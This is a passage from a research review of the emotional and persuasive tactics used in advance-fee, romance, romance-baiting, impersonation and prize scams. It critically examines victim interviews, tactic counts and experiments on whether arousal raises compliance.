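Some studies of scam emails report the share of messages that contained each tactic. These shares give a better idea of how many individual pitches combined the two kinds of tactic than totals for a whole collection do. For *Persuasion Strategies*, Naksawat, Akkakoson and Loi (2016) collected 50 advance-fee emails that they and people they knew had received in 2013. In these emails, often called Nigerian letters, or 419 scams after a section of Nigeria's criminal code, the sender promises a share of a fortune and then asks for fees to release it. The researchers coded the emails by hand, repeated the coding three weeks later, and had three linguists check the categories.

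All 50 emails asked the reader to comply in several steps, 48 appealed to greed, and 39 tried to look legitimate. Urgency appeared in 29, politeness in 27, expressions of trust in 24 and pity in 10. The overlap between appeals to greed and requests for a small first step is not very informative, because this kind of fraud can hardly proceed without asking for a reply and some personal details.

Greed and legitimacy make a better test. If 48 of the 50 emails had one and 39 had the other, the smallest possible overlap is

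48 + 39 − 50 = 37.

So at least 37 emails, or 74 percent, both offered a fortune and included details meant to look official. Atkins and Huang's 2013 study, which Naksawat and colleagues use for comparison, found excitement in 94 of 100 advance-fee emails and signs of authority in 84, so at least 78 had both.

The figures for urgency, 58 percent in one collection and 70 percent in the other, probably overstate how often these writers set a real deadline. In two of the three examples that Naksawat and colleagues give, the writer only asks for an urgent response. That phrase is common in business email and would alarm few people.

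Urgency is also among the seven principles that Frank Stajano and Paul Wilson, whose work Naksawat and colleagues summarise, drew from cons they documented and recreated for the BBC television series *The Real Hustle*. Their time principle is that people under time pressure decide differently, with less reasoning, which could be true even of someone calm. Among the other six, the need and greed principle is clearly about desire, while the herd and social compliance principles correspond to social proof and authority. Television producers have good reason to show cons that succeed, so the list is a better guide to which tactics can work than to how often scammers try them.

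Earlier studies of Nigerian letters concentrated on the stories. Dyrud (2005), in *I Brought You A Good News*, examined letters from the author's own inbox and found appeals to pity, trust and greed. Cukier, Nesselroth and Cody (2007) analysed a different set of 111 letters and described how their rich narratives appeal to greed, guilt and lust. In *Genres of Spam*, Cukier, Ngwenyama and Nesselroth-Woyzbun (2008) examined in more detail what appear to be the same 111 letters, which three professors at one university had received over a year. Cukier and colleagues warn that the letters are not representative, because all of them had got past the university's spam filters.

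Some letter writers claimed to be dying widows or persecuted heirs. Others posed as bankers and presented a slightly illegal transfer as taking back money from a corrupt government. Pity is prominent in these accounts, but it appeared in only 20 percent of the emails that Naksawat and colleagues counted and 31 percent of those that Atkins and Huang counted. Sad stories may be easier to remember than requests for a bank account number.

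These letters also show why the two kinds of tactic can be hard to separate. One writer mentioned a plane crash and linked to a genuine BBC report about it, which makes the story more believable and the sender more pitiable. The odd, old-fashioned English may be deliberate, judging by what some writers of such letters have said. According to Cukier and colleagues, it is meant to make readers feel sorry for an isolated sender and slightly superior, and so confident that they have the upper hand. A reader who feels this way has misjudged the risk but may be calm.

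### The "ether"

What scammers write and say to one another is better evidence that they think about arousal. Police raiding boiler rooms, which are offices that sell by telephone under high pressure, found forms that one caller fills in for the next. The first caller, the "opener", asks about age, marriage, income and past lottery wins. The "closer" rings later with a pitch based on the answers. Shadel and Pak reproduce a typical form, which has a list of credit cards and a line for the target's excitement level, with options that start at calm or doubtful. So at least some operations routinely recorded their targets' arousal.

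Con artists call the state they want victims in "ether". One told researchers in 2001 that his pitch put victims in a "haze of ether", and that he wanted to sell to them as often as he could before it wore off. Another, whom Shadel and Pak call Billy, said in 2006 that the ether could last from three minutes to three years, and that he maintained it by continuing to call. Loewenstein had only presumed that con men know strong feelings subside, but these two said so themselves, though they may have been boasting. Three years is too long for a single bout of excitement, but it would make sense if each call set the feeling off again.

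Shadel and Pak suggest that the ether comes from piling up many tactics in a short conversation. Their theory differs from Loewenstein's because about half of the tactics they counted need no strong feeling. The recordings can't show which theory is right, because the scammers were talking to investigators, not victims whose state of mind could be measured.

A training session can show what a company wants its sellers to do. In *Tricks of the trade*, DeLiema, Yon and Wilber (2014) analysed the transcript of a two-day seminar at Alliance for Mature Americans. In 1996 the authorities charged this company with deceiving 10,000 older Californians into buying living trusts and annuities, for a total of over $200 million. The researchers drew their themes from the transcript instead of starting with a fixed list.

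One theme was emotional arousal. Trainers taught agents to play on clients' fear of losing control of their money and independence, and on their wish to leave something to their families. Emotional stories were meant to make clients anxious, create urgency and get them to reveal private information. The trainers evidently regarded arousal as one tool among several. They also taught agents to build rapport, to blame probate lawyers and estate taxes so that the company looked like an ally, and to give clients an illusion of control. The seminar is evidence of what the company intended, but not of what agents did in clients' homes.

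The Stanford Center on Longevity's *Tricks Fraudsters Use* (2017), a guide for consumers, also uses the term "emotional ether". It advises waiting a few days between hearing a pitch and deciding, and cites research by DeLiema and colleagues alongside this advice. Waiting would help most against feelings that soon fade.

### Why a common tactic may not be an effective one

The fact that many scammers use a tactic is some evidence that it works, but only weak evidence. Scammers presumably drop methods that never make money, but they also copy each other's scripts, and a useless line can survive in a script that makes money for other reasons. None of the undercover calls could end with a real victim paying, so they can't be used to compare successful pitches with failed ones.

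Scammers might use more tactics when the target is harder to persuade. Coin callers used nearly 14 tactics per call and usually asked for less than $1,000, while recovery callers used fewer than four and asked for roughly $2,000 to $8,000. Shadel and Pak suggest that people who have just lost money are so eager to get it back that they need little persuading, and Billy said that lists of such people were the most valuable leads. Abusive threats may be rare because they suit only a few kinds of scam, so their rarity is weak evidence for Shadel and Pak's tentative conclusion that they work badly.

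The counts also lack a comparison with honest selling. The Consumer Fraud Research Group points out that a home-shopping programme uses many of the same tactics at once, with a friendly presenter, a crossed-out price, a countdown clock and a counter of items sold. Without legitimate sales calls coded in the same way, nobody can tell whether scammers use more of these tactics than other salespeople, or use them differently.

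Surveys offer a little evidence about how people respond. Kieffer and Mottola report that 29 percent of American adults aged 40 and over found a typical boast about a firm's credentials appealing, and that 30 percent of respondents liked a claim that an investment had made hundreds of people rich. People who find a sentence appealing won't necessarily send money, but these answers suggest that the calmer tactics also attract some people. Researchers can learn more by varying the message and recording who would respond, and Klapatch and colleagues have compared responses to different types of scam letter.

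Finally, the surviving material over-represents certain victims and approaches. The undercover tapes contain calls to people already on lists of past victims, and a scammer may need less groundwork with them than with strangers. In a survey that Kieffer and Mottola cite, 34 percent of people who had taken part in a fraudulent investment met the seller through a friend. An investigator who takes over a phone line will seldom record such an introduction, or the weeks of conversation before a romance scammer asks for money.

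## Interviews with victims: the order in which tactics are used

A recorded call or a letter usually captures one moment of a scam. Victims can describe what came before it, and the order seems to matter. One man whom Whitty interviewed had broken off with an online partner after two weeks, when the partner claimed to be on a business trip to Nigeria and in need of money. The interview revealed that a second scammer, who claimed to live in Romania, was also deceiving him. This scammer had waited more than a year before asking for money, and the man thought the relationship was genuine. This is only one case, and the mention of Nigeria may have put him on guard as much as the early request did. But a list of the tactics each scammer used would probably miss the main difference between them, which was how long they waited before asking for money.

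### Romance scams

In *Anatomy of the Online Dating Romance Scam*, Whitty (2015) divided these scams into five stages: the profile, grooming, the sting, sexual abuse and revelation. She used 20 interviews, 200 posts from a support website and a further two-hour interview with a British officer who had investigated such scams for four years and questioned some of the scammers.

Victims first saw a fake profile with an attractive photograph. The men in these profiles were often well-off widowers or army officers, and the women were usually no older than thirty and often poor. Many victims thought such a match was unlikely in real life but hoped it was possible. Online daters normally check a profile by meeting the person within a few weeks, but these scammers claimed to be working or living abroad, which ruled out a meeting and gave them an excuse for every later delay.

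Grooming lasts from a couple of weeks to a year. The scammer declares love within a week or two, moves the conversation off the dating site, and writes morning and night. Victims told the scammer things they had never told anyone, and often described the experience as therapeutic. They realised only later how little they had learned in return. Towards the end of this stage the scammer may ask for perfume or a phone, probably to see whether the victim will comply. One woman hesitated, received a bunch of red roses, and then agreed to further requests.

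Most of the people Whitty interviewed had dismissed a friend or relative's warning that they were being duped. A woman she calls Ann had a sceptical friend who stopped doubting when the scammer sent a huge box of flowers, with chocolates and a teddy bear. Ann then started sending money. Asking a friend helps only if the friend has better evidence than the victim, and Ann's friend was judging by the same gifts.

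The sting can take four routes. In the most common one, the scammer asks for small sums and then invents a crisis. One woman had an hour and a half to find £2,500 for "diplomatic seals" on her partner's bags. She arranged an overdraft, went home to fetch her ID, and paid within the hour. Other women who paid for such seals were told that the money had arrived too late, that customs had found gold and cash in the bags, and that they would lose it all unless they paid about £20,000. Some scammers added that the fortune was not entirely legal. Their victims feared that going to the police would incriminate them, so they kept quiet without being told to.

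Other scammers start with the crisis. If the victim refuses to pay, they may ask for less, as one did by going from $2,000 to $300. Some victims never face a crisis, only regular small requests for plane tickets, bills or tuition, which can go on for a couple of years. Affection and habit seem to have been enough to keep these victims paying without panic.

When the scam involved a crisis, victims remembered euphoria in the early weeks and anxiety later, and many hoped the euphoria would return once the crisis had passed. Some scammers also threatened to end the relationship if the victim did not send money. This threat works only because of the grooming, since few people would pay to keep hearing from a stranger.

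In a few cases, when the money ran out, scammers pressed victims into sexual acts in front of a webcam. The final stage is revelation, when victims learn the truth, often from the police. Some were more upset about losing the relationship than about the money, even though they had mortgaged their houses. The scam may resume even then. One scammer came back posing as an African police officer who claimed to have made an arrest and offered to return the stolen money for a fee.

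### Romance-baiting scams

Oak and Shafiq (2025), in *Hello, is this Anna?*, interviewed 26 victims of romance-baiting scams and divided the scam into seven stages: lure, bond, bait, feed, squeeze, cut and encore. (A simpler division, into hook, line and sinker, covers much the same ground.)

The lure can be as simple as a text that seems meant for someone else. The target feels curious, or just polite, and has no reason to check anything because nobody has asked for anything. During the bond, which lasted three to eleven months, the scammer built affection and trust. By the end of it, the target may see the scammer as the friend they would normally ask about a new acquaintance who gave financial advice.

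The scammer introduces an investment as bait. The target is interested, perhaps flattered, and has little reason to ask what the adviser stands to gain, because the adviser seems to care about them. Asyalı et al. argue that scammers also manipulate their victims' need for self-growth, so learning to trade may feel like self-improvement. Oak and Shafiq's interviewees also described pressure to keep the investment secret, which would have stopped relatives from questioning it.

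In the feed, the target puts in a modest sum, sees a profit and feels excited. Many cautious people would now test the platform by taking some money out, and the scammers let them. A small calculation shows why this reassures people so much. Suppose a victim thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the platform is genuine. A genuine platform would certainly pay. If the victim assumes that a fake one would pay only one time in ten, a successful withdrawal raises the chance that it is genuine to

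0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 91%.

If fake platforms pay small sums as reliably as genuine ones, a successful withdrawal is no evidence that the platform is genuine, and the estimate should stay at 50 percent. The victim's reasoning is sound, but it relies on the false assumption that fake platforms are less likely to pay, which would mislead a calm person as easily as an excited one.

The squeeze lasted from one to seven months. The scammers pushed for larger deposits and gave targets a new reason to hurry every day, which made targets afraid of missing out. The advice to sleep on a decision doesn't work against this, because the scammers present another urgent opportunity the next day.

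At the cut, the scammers block a large withdrawal and demand taxes or fees, and the victim's excitement gives way to the fear of losing everything. A frightened victim may see a last payment as the only way to save the rest, and may not ask, as a calm person might, why the platform can't take the tax out of the balance. In the encore, scammers return and try to take more from victims who are desperate to recover their loss, as in the recovery scams that Shadel and Pak studied.

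*Psychological Processes of Telecommunications Fraud* describes a similar shift from hope of gain to fear of loss in other scams. Researchers interviewed 71 people whom the police in Chongqing, China, had registered as fraud victims. They built a three-stage model from 46 of the interviews, and the other 25 added no new main categories. In the model, the scammer wins the victim's trust, then stirs up strong emotion, and finally the victim loses control over their actions. One victim received three small payments, about ¥816 ($120) in all. Others expected a reward, but the scammers then told them that a task had failed or their money was frozen, and that they had to pay to fix the problem. From then on, they were paying to avoid a loss as well as to make a gain. Some continued after they had begun to notice contradictions.

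### Impersonation scams: two cases

In an impersonation scam, the fear comes first. *The Scammers' Psychological Warfare* retells the case of Charlotte Cowles, a financial columnist in New York who lost $50,000 in October 2023. A caller who claimed to work for Amazon reported suspicious activity on her account, and knew her date of birth and the last four digits of her social security number. The caller transferred her to a supposed FTC official, who said she was linked to money laundering and drug trafficking and that two states had warrants for her arrest. He then reassured her that he was there to help, and transferred her to a supposed CIA investigator. The investigator promised to clear up the case and protect the $80,000 in her savings if she spoke to no one and followed instructions without delay.

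In *The Day I Put $50000 in a Shoe Box*, Cowles (2024) describes how a scammer on the phone told her to withdraw $50,000 and give it to one of his associates for safekeeping. As she waited on the pavement outside her home with the cash, she begged him, "Don't let anyone hurt me". By then she was looking to him for protection from a danger that he and his colleagues had invented.

The scammers persuaded Cowles gradually, over five hours on the phone, as she told Tuchman (2024) in *Financial advice columnist shares warning about phone scams*. Each supposed official made the next one more believable, and the payment looked like a precaution. Bank staff are likely to ask for a day or two's notice of a large cash withdrawal, partly because they suspect fraud, according to Bits about Money's *Two Americas, one bank branch, and $50,000 cash*. Such a wait would have forced the scammers to keep Cowles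 frightened and silent overnight.

In August 2024 Ruchika Tandon, a doctor in the Indian city of Lucknow, lost nearly 25 million rupees (about $300,000) in what Indians call a "digital arrest", a scam in which callers pose as police and keep the victim under video surveillance. The BBC's *'You are under digital arrest'* describes the sequence. First, a supposed telecoms official told her that her number would be cut off because of 22 complaints about harassing messages. A "senior police officer" then accused her of laundering money for human traffickers and warned that police would arrest her within five minutes, while voices in the background shouted for her arrest. She was angry, and kept saying that it couldn't be true.

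The officer then seemed to soften and offered to persuade the federal investigators to keep her in "digital custody" instead of a cell. He also said the case was a matter of national secrecy. Her phone could not make video calls, so the scammers made her drive to a shop and buy one that could. For the next six days they watched her through its camera while she cooked and slept. They made her tell her hospital and relatives that she was ill, and when an uncle visited they ordered her to hide under a bed. They asked her more than 700 questions and staged a trial. When she broke down, they told her to breathe deeply and relax, saying she had only laundered money, not killed anyone.

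Tandon emptied half a dozen accounts, believing that she would get the money back after "government verification". She did not search the internet for "digital custody" until she was back at work, when she found reports of the same scam. She still could not accept it, and went to the police hoping that the officers who had held her were real.

The scammers first frightened both women, then presented an official who offered a way out, and then ordered them to tell nobody. The deadline came at different points. The scammers threatened Tandon with arrest in five minutes before they offered any help, whereas they told Cowles there was no time to waste once the "CIA" had a plan for her savings. The offer of rescue matters because fear alone might send a person to a lawyer or the police, but in these cases the scammers also provided someone who offered to help.

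These scams may depend on secrecy more than on any other tactic. Nilanjan Mukhopadhyay, an author and journalist in Delhi, spent 28 hours under a similar "arrest" and had already moved his funds so they were ready to transfer. Then he was asked a question about his investments that seemed odd coming from a police officer. He slipped out of the room and spoke briefly to his wife, and friends told her to disconnect the modem, which ended the scam. He had begun to doubt before he spoke to anyone, so secrecy was not the only thing keeping him there, but doubt alone had not freed him.

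### Hours and months

The scam against Cowles took five hours. The one against Tandon involved almost constant calls over eight days, according to The National's *'Digital arrest'* (2025). In Oak and Shafiq's interviews, the shortest bonding stage and the shortest squeeze stage add up to four months, not counting any other stages.

Loewenstein's account of fear that soon subsides fits the five hours well. The week is harder to explain this way, but Tandon was rarely left alone to think, and each new accusation or threat could have frightened her again. She slept on the decision several times, but with the camera running. So a pause may help more because contact stops and the target can look things up or talk to somebody than because time passes.

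Victims of romance-baiting scams had months to think and to call a friend, so scammers cannot rely on keeping people too agitated to check. They have to make the checks seem to confirm their story, for example by sending flowers that win over a doubtful friend or by letting a test withdrawal go through. Most of the preparation therefore consists of building a false belief.

### Bad moments

Some people were already under strain when the scammer reached them. DeLiema, Volker and Worley (2023), in *Consumer Experiences with Gift Card Payment Scams*, interviewed 27 people whom scammers had told to pay with gift cards, which criminals can cash remotely and anonymously. Stress at work, an unmet financial or emotional need, or a recent event that matched the scammer's story made people more vulnerable. Some had been rushing to an appointment or had just woken up. *The Scammers’ Psychological Warfare*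 describes a dentist who was driving when he took a call about missed jury duty. He had received a summons and forgotten it, so the threat of arrest sounded plausible.

The gift-card victims described something like dissociation, a sense of being cut off from their own thoughts and feelings. AARP's *Receiving a Gift Card* lists fear, panic and "loss of reasoning" during the encounter. It is based on 35 interviews, probably with many of the same people. Which?, a British consumer organisation, found that many of the 20 payment-scam victims it interviewed were especially stressed, tired or distracted at the time.

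Shop staff sometimes tried to intervene, and refusing to sell the cards worked better than questioning the customer. A customer can answer a question with a cover story or insist on buying, but a refusal stops the payment whatever the customer believes. It also gives a frightened person time away from the till.

Most adults are tired or rushed some of the time, so interviews with victims alone can't show that strain raises the risk. For *A Moment's Notice*, Williams, Choi-Allum and colleagues (2022) surveyed 3,280 American adults in detail, including 1,085 who had lost money to a scam. Victims reported stronger emotional arousal and more stressful life events, an average of 4.0 against 1.9 for the others. This is better evidence, though victims had also encountered 58 percent more scams, which gave them more chances to lose money. Victims may also report more stressful events because they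 search their memories harder for reasons for their loss.

### How far to trust the accounts

Victims give these accounts after learning they were scammed, so a morning message that felt like affection at the time is now described as "grooming". That is a fair description of what the scammer was doing, but it can make a muddled few months look more orderly than they were. *Psychological Processes of Telecommunications Fraud* warns against treating its stages as a record of what victims thought or felt at the time.

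Victims' accounts of their feelings are probably the weakest part of the evidence. Victims may understate their feelings, if memories of feeling fade as Loewenstein thought, or overstate them, because panic is a less shameful explanation than greed. The order of events is easier to trust, at least where researchers see the records of payments and messages.

Details can differ even between papers by one researcher. Whitty's 2013 paper describes a woman who sent more than £90,000 over a weekend. She seems to reappear in *Anatomy of the Online Dating Romance Scam*, which uses the same 20 interviews, but there her loss is about £70,000. The earlier paper also describes scammers blackmailing victims with webcam recordings, whereas the later one reports that no participant mentioned blackmail. Neither discrepancy affects the order of the stages. Oak and Shafiq worked from notes instead of recordings,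 so nobody can check the victims' exact words.

A bigger problem is who gets interviewed. People who hang up on the false official or ignore the misdirected text have no complete scam to describe, so a model built from victims' accounts makes each stage seem to lead naturally to the next, when most targets may drop out at every step. Four of Whitty's 20 interviewees had lost no money, but they too had been taken in by the relationship. The FINRA Foundation's *Exposed to Scams* more usefully interviewed 17 targets, some of whom lost money and some of whom did not. Even a much larger study of this kind would depend on people remembering scams they dismissed in seconds.

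The way researchers find victims also affects the findings. Oak and Shafiq interviewed 26 of 64 volunteers, and none had lost more than $185,000. *An Explorative Study of Pig Butchering Scams* (2024) drew its cases from news reports, where the average loss for a single victim was $537,770. Reporters presumably prefer dramatic cases, a bias that also applies to Cowles and Tandon. Most of the accounts also come from rich countries. In *What do we know about online romance fraud studies?*, Lazarus, Whittaker and colleagues reviewed 26 studies published between 2000 and 2021, and Malaysia was the only place outside the Global North where researchers had studied victims. Whitty's 2013 model was the dominant framework, so later researchers may have found her stages partly because they were looking for them.

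The table gives a typical order for each family of scam, using romance-baiting as the example of investment scams. Victims reported some of the feelings, and the others are inferred from what the tactic does.

| Family | Tactic | Feeling raised | Check displaced | Place in the sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Impersonation** | Accusation by a false official | Fear | Ringing the real organisation | First minutes |
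| | Offer of help from another official | Relief, dependence | Finding independent help | Soon after the accusation |
| | Order to tell nobody | Isolation | Asking a friend or relative | Before any payment |
| | Deadline or constant contact | Panic, exhaustion | Searching the internet, sleeping on it | Varies; may last until payment |
| **Romance** | Ideal partner who is abroad | Hope, attraction | Meeting in person | First contact |
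| | Daily affection | Infatuation, trust | Believing a sceptical friend | Two weeks to a year |
| | Request for a gift or small sum | Wish to please | Considering the likely total cost | Late in grooming, or start of the sting |
| | Urgent crisis | Anxiety for the partner | Confirming the story with someone independent | After trust; often repeated |
| **Investment** | Long friendship or romance before any advice | Affection, trust | Asking what the adviser gains | Bond, before the bait |
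| | Small withdrawal that succeeds | Excitement, confidence | Testing a withdrawal, which now misleads | Feed |
| | Daily pressure to add money | Fear of missing out | Sleeping on it | Squeeze |
| | Fee to release the balance | Fear of losing everything | Asking why the balance can't cover the fee | Cut |
| | New approach after the loss | Desperation, renewed hope | Asking the police or a bank first | Encore |

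## Experiments: does arousal raise compliance?

Victims can describe their feelings only afterwards, but in an experiment researchers can induce a feeling and ask separately about belief and action while it lasts. Very few have done this with anything like a scam. *The Scammers’ Psychological Warfare*, a 2026 review by Hanoch, Wood and colleagues, finds "only a handful" of studies that manipulate arousal directly and cites one example.

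### A rigged game and eight misleading advertisements

In *Emotional Arousal May Increase Susceptibility to Fraud in Older and Younger Adults* (2017), Kircanski, Notthoff and colleagues recruited 116 people aged 65 to 85 and 115 aged 30 to 40, and randomly assigned each to an excitement, anger or calm group.

The researchers used a computer game to produce the feelings. On each turn, the screen showed a sum of money and then, briefly, a star. Players who pressed a key in time won the money or avoided losing it. The researchers rigged some turns by leaving the star up until the player pressed the key or by removing it after a tenth of a second. In each round, players in the excitement group lost a large sum, such as $5, and then gradually won money to the sound of clapping or a cash register. Players in the anger group won a large sum and then gradually lost money to boos and buzzers. The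 calm group won or lost very little, without sound effects.

After each of the eight rounds, players rated how pleasant their feelings were and how aroused they felt, then looked at an advertisement for 30 seconds. The FTC had classed all eight advertisements as misleading. One greatly exaggerated how much fuel a car product would save. Players then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they believed a claim in the advertisement and how likely they would be to buy the product if cost didn't matter.

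The main analysis covers the 139 people whose feelings changed as intended. The table shows how much each aroused group's ratings differed from the calm group's, with 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Rating | Excitement group | Anger group |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to buy | +0.49 (0.08 to 0.90), *p* = .021 | +0.50 (0.09 to 0.91), *p* = .019 |
| Credibility of the claim | +0.07 (−0.32 to 0.46), *p* = .726 | +0.23 (−0.20 to 0.66), *p* = .289 |

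Both aroused groups rated their intention to buy about half a point higher. In the model's baseline group, this would raise the average rating from about 2.9 to 3.4, which is still on the unlikely side of the scale.

The credibility ratings did not change significantly, which is consistent with Loewenstein's theory. But the ranges are wide, and the study was too small to rule out that belief in the anger group rose as much as intention did, or more.

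Older people were keener than younger people to buy in all three groups, though this difference was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for mental speed and other abilities. The effect of arousal did not differ significantly between the two age groups. *Heightened Emotional States Increase Susceptibility to Fraud in Older Adults*, an earlier brief by Kircanski, Notthoff and colleagues, had reported an effect only in older people, as did Stanford News' *Financial fraud targeting older adults often involves appeals to emotions*. The brief is almost certainly based on the same data, since both papers report on 71 older and 68 younger people. It used only the first four rounds and analysed each age group separately, and a significant effect in only one group does not show that the effects differ. In the later article, excitement raised intention to buy by 0.55 among older people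 and 0.43 among younger people, and anger raised it by 0.63 and 0.35 respectively.

### The 92 people left out

People in the excitement group counted as "responders" if a score combining pleasantness and arousal rose by at least half a point. For the anger group, the score combined unpleasantness and arousal. In the calm group, responders were people whose arousal had not risen much. Between 52 and 59 percent of people in the excitement and anger groups were responders, depending on age. In the calm group, 67 percent of older people and 77 percent of younger people were responders.

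Random assignment makes groups comparable, but keeping only the responders makes them less so. Suppose half of all people are excitable and rate any advertisement at 3.5, while the other half are placid and rate it at 3.0, whatever their mood. Random assignment would give every group an average of about 3.25. If the researchers then kept only the excitable people in the aroused groups and only the placid people in the calm group, the averages would be 3.5 and 3.0. The half-point difference would look like an effect of arousal, even though mood didn't change anyone's rating. The real selection was far less extreme, but it could have biased the result in the same direction.

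In the study's defence, responders and non-responders did not differ significantly on anything the researchers measured beforehand, including age, education and mental abilities. The calm group's responders were also more willing to take investment risks than the excitement group's, which might make them keener to buy. But the researchers did not measure excitability or interest in the products, the traits most likely to bias the results.

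The definition of a responder is also loose. The score for pleasant arousal was

(arousal + pleasantness) / √2.

Participants counted as excited if their score rose by at least half a point, so someone who felt one point happier but no more agitated would qualify, with a gain of about 0.71. The researchers say in the article that they set this threshold in advance, but they derived it from the average changes in the study's own data.

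Kircanski and colleagues also looked at arousal and pleasantness separately. In the anger group, people were keener to buy if their arousal had risen more (*p* = .039) or if they felt worse (*p* = .027). In the excitement group, neither change predicted how keen people were to buy, although the researchers treat pleasantness as a predictor in their discussion. The evidence that arousal itself mattered therefore comes mainly from the anger group, which had 42 responders.

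What happens when the other 92 people go back in? The article reports that the effect was "mitigated", and leaves the figures to a supplement. Kircanski and colleagues take this as a sign that arousal was responsible, since people who had not become aroused diluted the effect. That is reasonable, but a small effect in the full sample would fit either explanation. If arousal adds half a point for everyone who feels it, 55 percent of the aroused groups should show the increase, and so should the 29 percent of the calm group who became agitated anyway. The expected difference between the groups is

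0.5 × (0.55 − 0.29) = 0.13.

A study of this size could not reliably distinguish an effect of 0.13 from zero. The effect would also shrink if arousal did nothing and the responders already differed from the other participants at the start.

### Arousal, optimism or a liking for luggage

Even if the effect is real, arousal may not be the cause. Excitement and anger might both have raised interest in the products by making people more optimistic about risk, as Lerner and Keltner's results suggest. A frightened group would have helped separate these two explanations, because fear is just as arousing but makes people pessimistic about risk. Kircanski and colleagues also did not ask players to name their emotions, so some of the "angry" players may have been anxious or disappointed instead.

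The advertisements also had nothing to do with the game. Buying a suitcase would not win back money lost in the game, whereas a frightened scam target pays because the caller says payment will end the danger. The experiment tested whether a feeling from one source carries over to a later, unrelated decision, so it may be weak evidence about paying for relief. Arousal could have a stronger effect in a real scam, where the caller both creates the fear and offers a supposed way to end it.

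The result is harder to apply to fraud because players said how much they would like to have a product, setting cost aside, and people can want a product without being willing to pay for it. The study also had no honest advertisements for comparison, so arousal may make people keener on shopping in general, which would help legitimate shops as much as scammers.

### Attention and time in phishing emails

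A phishing email is meant to trick people into revealing passwords or personal details. Wang and colleagues (2012), as cited by Kircanski and colleagues, found that people who attended to the visceral parts of such an email put less effort into processing it, paid less attention to signs of deception and were more likely to respond. Langenderfer and Shimp's theory would predict this. But a reader can focus on an alarming sentence without being alarmed, so the finding is better evidence about attention than about arousal.

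*Consumers’ response to mass market scam solicitations* (Klapatch, Hanoch and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment on time pressure by Jones and colleagues (2019). Participants judged whether emails were genuine or phishing, some with a five-minute limit and others with instructions to take their time. The hurried participants were worse at telling the two apart. People who did well on the cognitive reflection test, whose questions have tempting wrong answers, were better at it. Sensation seeking and two tests of mental control did not predict performance.

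In this experiment, the time limit affected the credibility judgement, which had not clearly changed in the rigged game. The experiment does not show whether the deadline also made people anxious, or whether an email that only demands a quick reply would have the same effect. The participants had less time, whereas someone who reads "urgent" in an email can still spend an hour considering it.

### Prize letters, hot and cold

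The first experiment in *Call to Claim your Prize* used a prize letter modelled on 25 that had deceived real victims. Some versions set a firm deadline, while others only asked readers to claim as soon as possible. The versions also differed in whether they said the reader's details had come from well-known shops or from an unnamed vendor. Of all readers, 48.8 percent said they were at least somewhat likely to ring the number in the letter, and the version they saw made no significant difference overall (*p* = .223).

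After controlling for everything else they had measured, the researchers did find one difference. Among letters with a deadline, those that named a famous shop drew more interest than those that didn't. This is better evidence for the effect of credentials than for the effect of urgency. A calendar date in the middle of a letter is unlikely to cause much arousal. The researchers also accept that their changes to the letters may have been too weak, and suggest trying a 24-hour limit in capital letters.

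Sixty-one percent of readers described the offer as a possible scam, so at least one reader in ten must have recognised that possibility and still been willing to ring. About 64 percent gave the legitimacy of the offer as a benefit of replying, so at least a quarter of readers mentioned both possibilities. Many readers seem to have thought that the letter might be either fraudulent or genuine, and that a phone call would do no harm.

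Wood, Hengerer and colleagues (2023), *Why comply?*, later compared "hot" letters, which are colourful and fun, directly with "cold" ones, which are plain and businesslike. A set of slides, Wood (2024), *Why Comply?*, gives more of the figures. Among 293 people recruited online, 38 percent expressed some intention to respond, and neither the letter's style nor the reader's age made a significant difference. In a second experiment, with 299 people, the researchers offered a prize of $50,000 or $500,000 and asked for either no fee or $100. The larger prize had no significant effect, but the fee put people off.

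In all these experiments, the best predictors of a person's intention to reply were how beneficial and how risky they thought it would be. Some readers also felt sure they could control what happened next. One thought the risk was low because the senders "don't have any information unless you give it to them". This reader was calm but mistaken, and believed they could ring a scammer, find out more and hang up.

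Klapatch and colleagues measured the colour in 215 real scam letters, counted words that expressed emotion or scarcity, and recorded the prizes and fees. A computer then sorted the letters into four groups. The group with the most emotional language had only 26 letters, while 80 letters were unemotional, 75 were negative in tone but plain in appearance, and 34 were colourful sweepstakes letters with many prizes. The scammers in this collection evidently relied heavily on letters that look like ordinary business post.

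The researchers then showed 281 adults one typical letter from one of the four groups. About 13 percent expressed some interest, but only 2 percent intended to send the fee, and none of those had read the emotional letter. According to the paper's abstract, intention to pay differed between the letters, but the results section reports no significant difference (*p* = .16). When the researchers divided people into interested and uninterested, one comparison was significant after correction. The emotional letter interested 6 percent of its readers, and the cold letter interested 22 percent (*p* = .04).

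This result is some evidence against the idea that emotional language helps a scammer, but it is not strong evidence that unemotional language works better. The letters also differed in prize and fee, and the study used only one letter of each type. Only about six people in the whole study were willing to pay, so even a doubling of compliance could easily have gone undetected.

### Large prizes and earlier victims

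For *Why do individuals respond to fraudulent scam communications and lose money?* (2013), Fischer, Lea and Evans mailed people a simulated scam and a questionnaire. They varied the size of the prize and whether the scam carried official-looking symbols. Some versions also encouraged readers to imagine how winning would feel, which comes closer to creating excitement than changing a colour. Klapatch and colleagues report that response rates varied little across the eight versions.

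Differences between people were clearer. Those who said they had complied with a scam before reacted more strongly to very large prizes and felt more positive emotion at the thought of winning. Fischer and colleagues describe both reactions as forms of visceral processing. These people also relied more on signs of official authority and differed from the others in self-confidence. Perhaps prizes easily excite some people, and averaging over all readers hides their response. This would fit Wood's experiment, in which a tenfold increase in the prize made no overall difference. But the comparison between people relies on their own reports of past scams, and experience of a scam may have changed how they think about prizes.

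The researchers also varied whether readers saw the scam flyer as soon as they opened the envelope or found it later, inside the questionnaire. The Stanford Center on Longevity, summarizing what appears to be the same experiment, calls the first arrangement "hot" and the second "cold", which is not how Wood uses those words. Prize size mattered to people who found the flyer inside the questionnaire, but for those who saw it first, its persuasive cues mattered more. People who consider a scam as a survey question may therefore misjudge what would sway them if it arrived in the post.

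### A test that felt real

Experimenters can avoid this problem by using a mock scam that participants believe is real. Yu, Mottola and colleagues (2023) contacted 644 older adults about a supposed breach of their accounts at a fictitious government agency. According to Wood's summary, 16.4 percent complied by giving personal information and another 15.1 percent engaged without complying, so about half of those who engaged complied.

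These are real actions, so the study is much better evidence of how many people might fall for such an approach, but it does not show that fear made them do it. Testing that would have required a calmer version of the message for comparison. Some people may have complied because they were worried, and others because the request sounded official and checking an account seemed sensible.

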